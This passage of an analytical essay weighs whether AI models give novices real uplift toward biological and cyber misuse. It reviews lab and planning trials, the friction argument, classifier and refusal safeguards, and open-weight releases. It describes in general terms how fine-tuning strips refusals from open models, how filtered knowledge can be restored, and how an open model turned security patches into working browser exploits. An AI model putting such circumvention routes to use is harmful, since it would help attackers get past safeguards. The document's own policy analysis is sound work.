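Some people took the Active Site result as confirmation that the real barrier is tacit knowledge. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If watching someone do the work helps most, the best substitute for a teacher was already on the internet. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

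Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” covers too much. It includes both muscle memory, which a beginner can acquire in days under supervision or weeks without it, and the judgement needed to diagnose an undocumented failure, which takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but contend that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which thousands of students, some still at school, learn every year.

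The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although scientists traditionally learn this from a mentor. That result supports Jia and colleagues on individual skills. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even with a free laboratory, supplies and eight weeks of paid time. Most students who learn these skills have teachers, so their success is weaker evidence that someone could learn them alone.

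In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND offered a different explanation for the failures. They went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Since only 12 of them finished, most appeared to have failed during the hands-on work.

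Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. If we count only these 29, who could have succeeded, the 12 successes give a success rate at the bench of up to 41%, compared with 21% for all 56. Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, and the models often gave wrong advice about it.

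This is good evidence that bad advice contributed to the weak result, and Hong and colleagues had reported that the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. But the hands-on work was still a barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The 41% success rate covers only people with AI, so it doesn't measure uplift.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems likely, because more people would begin lab work with a viable plan, though they might still fail to complete the experiment.

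Automation might reduce the need for practical skill more directly. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and operate the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, supply it and deal with some breakdowns. Turner notes that the designers did not measure how much the laboratory would help a beginner.

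### Newer models and expert users

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models. The nearest substitute, published in July, is a planning trial that Gupta and colleagues ran for Amazon with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Each of the 527 participants planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. They had some basic education relevant to the threat, except in the nuclear part, which required none. Some used a search engine, some used an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released, and some wrote a plan with the search engine and revised it with the model on another day. Experts graded the plans without knowing how participants had produced them.

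Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both in plans people wrote from scratch and in plans they revised. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four. The standard is strict, so the model may still have helped with the other plans. Because the model is unnamed, outsiders cannot tell how it compares with the best models of 2026.

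Another objection is that beginners are the wrong people to test. Trained biologists already have much of the practical skill that beginners lack, so good advice may remove a larger share of their remaining obstacles. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts gained more than the students, although OpenAI had also given the experts a version of GPT-4 that would not refuse. In Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a virology planning task with AI, compared with 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

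Anthropic has since focused mainly on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work, according to MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. In its report on the earlier Mythos 5, it judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

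This objection is strong if the concern is the chance that an attempt succeeds. It is less relevant to trivial inconveniences, because an expert determined to carry out an attack will put up with a long literature search. Both concerns apply to capable people who are deterred by the search, but none of these trials studied them.

### Ability and willingness

All of these trials recruited people to do a task and then measured how well they did it. In terms of the earlier calculation, the trials estimate how AI changes the chance of finishing but provide little evidence about how many people would start. Alexander's essay is about whether people start. Nearly all of his readers could have emailed in a post, but few did.

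The trials remove this kind of friction by design. Active Site provided a laboratory and paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Gupta and colleagues also supplied a motive by giving each participant a page about an imaginary attacker's life and grievances, along with a target and a budget. People who would have given up after an hour of tedious reading had a reason to continue. A trial could therefore find no uplift even if a model would lead many more people to attempt an attack.

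In Active Site's trial, participants could choose which of the available tasks to attempt, and people with AI began more of them. This gives the friction argument a little support. Hong and colleagues describe finding an approach and identifying materials as barriers that can stop people before any meaningful work begins, and the result suggests that a model lowers those barriers for a beginner. But these people were already in a laboratory, being paid to do legal work. The virus task was also open only to people who had succeeded at growing cells, and more of the AI group had done so. AI also did not keep more people in the trial, since 64 in each group met the attendance requirement.

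The evidence on how the work felt is mixed. The two groups at Active Site reported similar effort and frustration. In the computer trial, people with AI expressed more frustration than the control group but also more confidence. Their frustration counts against the claim that AI makes difficult work feel easy, but their confidence fits the version of the argument in which people are more likely to try something that looks feasible, whether or not it is.

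Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If every outbreak came from beginners like those in the trial, and the number of attempts stayed the same, a fivefold rise in success would mean about five times the risk. The lower forecast suggests that the forecasters expect much of the risk to come from other people or to depend on other obstacles.

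Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing comes closer to testing willingness, because the students could ignore the anti-censorship tool they received. Researchers could run a similar experiment by offering people free AI help with amateur biology and counting how many used it without being paid to. The existing uplift trials are more like the paid quizzes in Beijing, since they give participants a reason to do the work from the first day.

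## Safeguards and open-weight release, 2024 to 2026

No trial has measured willingness directly, but AI companies and governments have still had to decide on safeguards and model releases. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter largely about AI, offered a general way to think about such decisions in *Levels of Friction* (2025). He starts from Alexander's post and argues that how hard something is to do often matters more than whether it is legal.

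His scale has seven levels. Level 0 covers things that are automatic or heavily subsidised, level 1 covers things that are legal and easy, and level 2 covers things that are available but annoying to get. Level 3 covers things that are illegal or tricky, level 4 covers crimes such as murder, and level 5 covers terrorism and nuclear weapons, which governments go to extraordinary lengths to prevent. Level 6 covers things that are physically impossible, such as perpetual motion.

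Mowshowitz claims that AI moves many tasks from level 2 to level 1 or even 0. Applying for a job used to be tedious enough that employers could read the applications they received, but AI-assisted applications now flood public postings for software jobs. AI could also lead to a flood of lawsuits, which courts might not be able to handle. In both cases, the tedium helped keep the system working, though nobody had designed it to do so.

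He thinks friction is bad by default, but that antisocial acts should stay at level 2 or higher and be harder than the useful alternatives. His main example is sports gambling in the United States, where participation rose sharply once people could bet on their phones. He would let people gamble at physical locations, much as Alexander joked about putting the drug shop at the end of a potholed road.

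Gambling and job applications attract many casual actors, so the threshold model predicts large effects there. Terrorism is at level 5 for many reasons besides tedious reading, including policing, scarce materials and most people's horror of it. A chatbot that removes the reading leaves the other obstacles in place. Mowshowitz says future AI may make acts at levels 3 to 5 very easy, but he gives no evidence for this. His essay is therefore more persuasive about spam and nuisance lawsuits than about weapons.

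*Cheaper/faster/easier makes for step changes*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, also invokes "Beware Trivial Inconveniences", though without naming Alexander. Its author used a language model to make note-taking easier, by a loosely estimated factor of 20, and went from taking no notes to taking 20 to 30 a day. The model made it easier to record, find and read notes, and the author thinks the value came from improving all of these steps together. This is one person's account of something they already wanted to do. If the same is true of harmful projects, a model that eases only the search for information would change behaviour less than one that helps with every step.

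### Imperfect safeguards on hosted models

When a company hosts a model on its own servers, it can train the model to refuse, screen questions and answers with a separate classifier, check who its customers are, and close accounts. These safeguards do not stop everyone, and most beginners in the computer trial had little trouble getting dual-use information.

The friction argument supports keeping safeguards that can be bypassed. A refusal may be enough to deter a casual user, and a committed user has to spend time looking for a way around it, which gives the company more chances to notice. If the company has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, a user who needs 20 attempts has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of going unnoticed, and one who needs 100 has a chance of less than 1%. The real odds are better for a skilled user, who learns from failures and can open new accounts. Still, a safeguard may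 expose many users before they get past it, much as the firewall makes VPN users easier to identify.

The friction argument depends on the lack of an easy substitute, because a casual user who meets a refusal can try another company's model.

### Las Vegas and the blocked scientists

On 1 January 2025, a serving American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him information already publicly available online and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

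This statement uses the substitution principle to defend a product. It may be accurate, but it leaves out whether the soldier would have found the same material, or gone ahead, without the chatbot. He had military training and had resolved to carry out an attack, which suggests that having to use a search engine would have been only a small obstacle. The case shows that a person planning violence may choose a chatbot for convenience, but not that the convenience caused the violence.

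In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). There were several such cases that year. Barmann's *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (2026) reports that one involved a foreign military laboratory working on a mosquito-borne virus.

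The friction argument concerns beginners who are put off by small obstacles. These scientists already had training, and at least some had laboratories, so an afternoon of searching would hardly have stopped them. The cases fit better with the worry that models help experts get further. They also support the argument for detection, since Anthropic could find these users only because they were using a model that ran on its computers.

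However, threat reports reveal little about casual actors, because someone who asks one alarming question, is refused and gives up leaves little to investigate. Even if safeguards turned away thousands of such people, the published cases would mostly involve persistent actors. The absence of novices from those cases is therefore weak evidence that novices are not a problem.

### What safeguards cost legitimate users

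Anthropic could not determine whether the scientists' research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). Some of those it cut off may have been doing ordinary or even protective work. Vaccine researchers also study dangerous viruses, and their questions can resemble a weapon maker's.

The threshold model also applies to these users. A biologist who keeps running into refusals may stop using the model for that kind of work, and a casual legitimate user will give up sooner than a committed attacker. Since legitimate biologists vastly outnumber attackers, a filter that rarely refuses them by mistake can still affect many more good projects than bad ones. If 100,000 biologists and ten attackers use a model, a filter that stops 1% of the biologists and 90% of the attackers would stop 1,000 biologists and nine attackers.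 Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the nine could have done and how easily the 1,000 can get the block lifted.

To reduce this drawback, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deep Ignorance* that a company could keep dual-use knowledge out of a hosted model and give trusted users access to it through a separate database. Ordinary users would face no extra checks, but scientists who needed the database would have to prove who they are. This requirement is also friction, and it would fall hardest on students and on researchers outside well-known institutions.

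Companies can also delay a release until their filters improve. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic separately decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says was mainly to secure its models against theft and improve their alignment.

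Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". This is largely true for a hosted model, but the developer's choices matter much less for a model that anyone can download.

### When anyone can download the model

The retrained Llama model in the 2023 hackathon had already shown how cheaply outsiders can remove refusals. By 2025, developers had tried many ways of making safeguards harder to remove, but O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid these protections. Even retraining for a harmless purpose can weaken safeguards. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer also cannot monitor how they use it, close their accounts or recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

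Open weights also let one committed person remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy. On a hosted model, each person who wants to misuse it must get past the safeguards, and the company can repair a weakness once it finds one. If removing the safeguards from an open model takes 100 hours and 1,000 people use the result, the average effort is six minutes per person. All but one of them only have to find and download a file, so the original safeguards no longer deter casual users.

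They may still face other obstacles, because the largest open models need expensive computers or a rented server, and a casual user may not know how to run one. Other people can remove these obstacles too, by offering the altered model through a website.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If safeguards are easy to remove after training, developers could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a list of keywords to find documents about dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the keywords, about 8% of the material in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a small classifier in the last stage to spare harmless documents. Filtering took less than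 1% of the computing power used for training.

The models answered biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Retraining on harmless text, which quickly broke a leading alternative safeguard, had no effect on the filtered models' resistance.

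In absolute terms, this is a modest obstacle. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to do it could easily continue for longer. They think the real difficulty would be getting good training text. The set they used, together with its test questions, had cost its makers more than $200,000, and they suggest that a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore replaces a cheap job with one that may need money and expertise. However, once one person has retrained the model and shared it, filtering does not slow down anyone who downloads that version.

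Another weakness is that a model can use knowledge it never learned if someone supplies the text. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions from 1,000 scientific abstracts, each meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had read the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and supplied text together.

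In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues play down this weakness, arguing that anyone who can give a model a search tool could use the tool without the model. This use of the substitution principle is reasonable for questions that become trivial once the right page is open, and Zhang and colleagues saw no gain from AI on the one problem set where everyone already had the key paper. But someone still has to find and recognise the right page, and a model with a search tool can do that too. Filtering is therefore more useful when a model works from memory than when it can search the web.

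The models were also small and weak by the standards of 2025, and the tests were multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show that filtering would still work in a model that can deduce the missing facts. Several leading developers had said by then that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

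### The case for release

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is the main official American study of the question. In it, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, judged open models by their marginal risk. It found too little evidence to justify current restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

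Policy since then has mostly favoured openness. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI relied on a related comparison when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI first retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and hacking. The retrained model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3. Compared with open models already available for download, it added at most a little capability in biology and did not substantially advance what was possible.

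This extends the "already on the internet" argument from information to models. The extended version is much better in one respect, because the substitute is another model that can explain, answer questions and adapt to the user. Switching from one open model to a similar one saves little effort. Withholding gpt-oss would not have removed the others, so OpenAI had good reason to think its decision made little difference.

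The argument is weaker if every developer relies on it. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model 5% more dangerous than the best one available. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but the last model is 63% more dangerous than the original, since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. Measuring each release against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of the releases, would show the total increase. But it would be unfair to the tenth company, which could not reverse the other nine releases by keeping its own model closed.

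The benefits of openness also matter when deciding whether to release a model's weights. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. Open models, including those released by O'Brien and colleagues, also let researchers outside the big companies study safety. According to Mozilla, the best open model costs 60% as much as the leading closed one.

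Several of these benefits need only small or specialised models. A phone app for cassava leaves, for example, would still be available under a rule that applied only to the most capable systems. Such a rule would end the price advantage and the independence from a few companies, and people who want a choice of strong models would lose the most.

### How long the friction lasts

Safeguards on hosted models keep an ability away from casual users only until an open model has it too. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how long that takes from a general index of model performance. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

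These figures include the time since each open model came out. Kimi's weights became public on 4 November, 64 days after the closed model whose standard it matched. Several earlier flagship releases took between two and a half and a little over four months. A general index may also conceal differences between subjects. Barry's data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in hacking and computer security, but neither it nor the general index measures biology.

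On these estimates, good safeguards on closed models delay the added risk by months rather than years. In the earlier invented example, the worst case raised the expected number of successful biological attacks from 0.01 to 0.05 a year. Delaying that increase by three months would avoid about 0.01 successful attacks, and a delay of six and a half months would avoid about 0.02. That reduction matters a lot if a successful attack could kill millions, but the open model would eventually bring the same increase. The delay is more useful if people use it to prepare.

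Computer security is an early test. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it warned that the spread of hacking abilities like the model's could have severe consequences. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from the start. He wrote that the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that there was little public sign of harm more than a month after its release.

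A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed in October. Lambert largely stood by his argument but became nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes software companies now faced. The wave does not settle the matter, because many of the disclosures came with fixes and public reports rarely establish whether an attacker used an open model.

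Epoch AI gave a clearer example of what an open model makes easier. Software makers often publish a security fix before users receive the update, and a skilled person can work out from the fix how to attack anyone who has not updated. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

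The fixes were already on the internet, so under a strict reading of the substitution principle they would pose no added danger. But turning a fix into an attack had required scarce expertise, which the model supplied for the price of a laptop. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it, so the model removes one of several obstacles. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. A population without a vaccine can't be protected as quickly, so a few months of delay is harder to use in biology.
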